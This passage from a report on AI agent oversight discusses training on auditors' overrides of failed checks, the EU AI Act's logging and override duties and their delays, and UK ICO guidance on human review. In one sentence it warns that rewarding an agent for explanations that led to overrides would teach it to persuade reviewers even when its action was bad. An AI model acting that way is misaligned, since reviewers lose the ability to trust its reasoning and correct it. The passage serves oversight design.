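### Overrides as training labels

If a developer treats all 45 overrides as examples of good behaviour, six of the labels are wrong by the auditors' count. Leaving out every overridden case would avoid those six errors but also discard 39 useful corrections. The auditor's judgement is a better source of labels, kept separate from the verdict and the disposition.

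A check trained only on overrides would learn only to be more lenient, because every override is an example of the check being too strict. After a few rounds of training, it would fail fewer actions, and the override rate would drop whether or not the check had become more accurate. The training data also needs failures that auditors confirmed and passes that they judged wrong.

To find out whether a new version is better, the team can keep a set of audited cases out of training and run every version on them. It can also run the old and new versions side by side for a month and have someone examine the actions on which their results differ.

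The agent shouldn't learn from the written reasons. Rewarding it for explanations that led to overrides would teach it to persuade reviewers even when its action was bad.

*Human review*, part of the guidance on auditing AI from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that reviewers' mistakes can corrupt a system and cause errors it wouldn't otherwise have made. It also advises having a way to re-review decisions if a "rogue" reviewer has made bad ones. With individual logins, a team can find and remove all of that person's labels. The ICO's advice was written for decisions about people, and the other recommendations on training labels are based on reasoning.

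### What EU law requires

According to Racioppi's summary of the EU's AI Act, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, and Article 14 requires effective human oversight, including the ability to interrupt or override the system. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) splits that ability into disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. It treats the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags as mandatory log fields, and gives six months as the minimum time for keeping logs under Article 19.

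These duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them. It came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

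The high-risk classes cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they would include an agent that ranked job applicants but probably exclude most coding agents.

The Act also uses "override" in a different sense, to mean a person overruling the AI system (Article 14). An engineer who overrides a failed check overrules the agent's safeguard and lets the agent's action through. The two meanings coincide only when the check is itself an AI model. A company could therefore give people full power to stop its agent and still have no rule about who may allow an action that failed a check.

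Keeping entries for six months is also too short for exemptions. In the example month, the oldest open exemption was 211 days old, so the entry that created it could already be gone. A better rule, also based on reasoning, is to keep each entry until at least six months after the exemption ends and until an auditor has examined it.

### What the UK regulator advises

The ICO's guidance is closer to the record proposed here. The ICO advises organisations to log each time a human reviewer overrides an AI decision and why, and to log what the reviewer considered. It also says reviewers should have manageable caseloads and enough independence to influence senior managers. As an option, it suggests "mystery shopping", which is similar to planting failures. Testers supply deliberately misleading information to find out whether the reviewer's input is meaningful.

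The guidance concerns decisions that use personal data, so it would cover an agent that handles benefit claims but not one that edits code containing no information about people. Stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), these rules also cover decisions that a person merely "rubber-stamped".

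The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions on March 31, 2026 (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* explains that the draft emphasises clear records of how and when people took part. Human involvement counts only if somebody reviews every decision about a person while it can still be changed, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. A random audit of 60 overrides can show how well reviewers work, but it can't replace their review of each case.

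The ICO is also working on rules specifically for agents. Between October 8 and November 20, 2026, it asked companies for evidence on subjects including logging and responsibility for agents' actions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) lists tamper-evident logs among the topics. The request creates no new duties, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.
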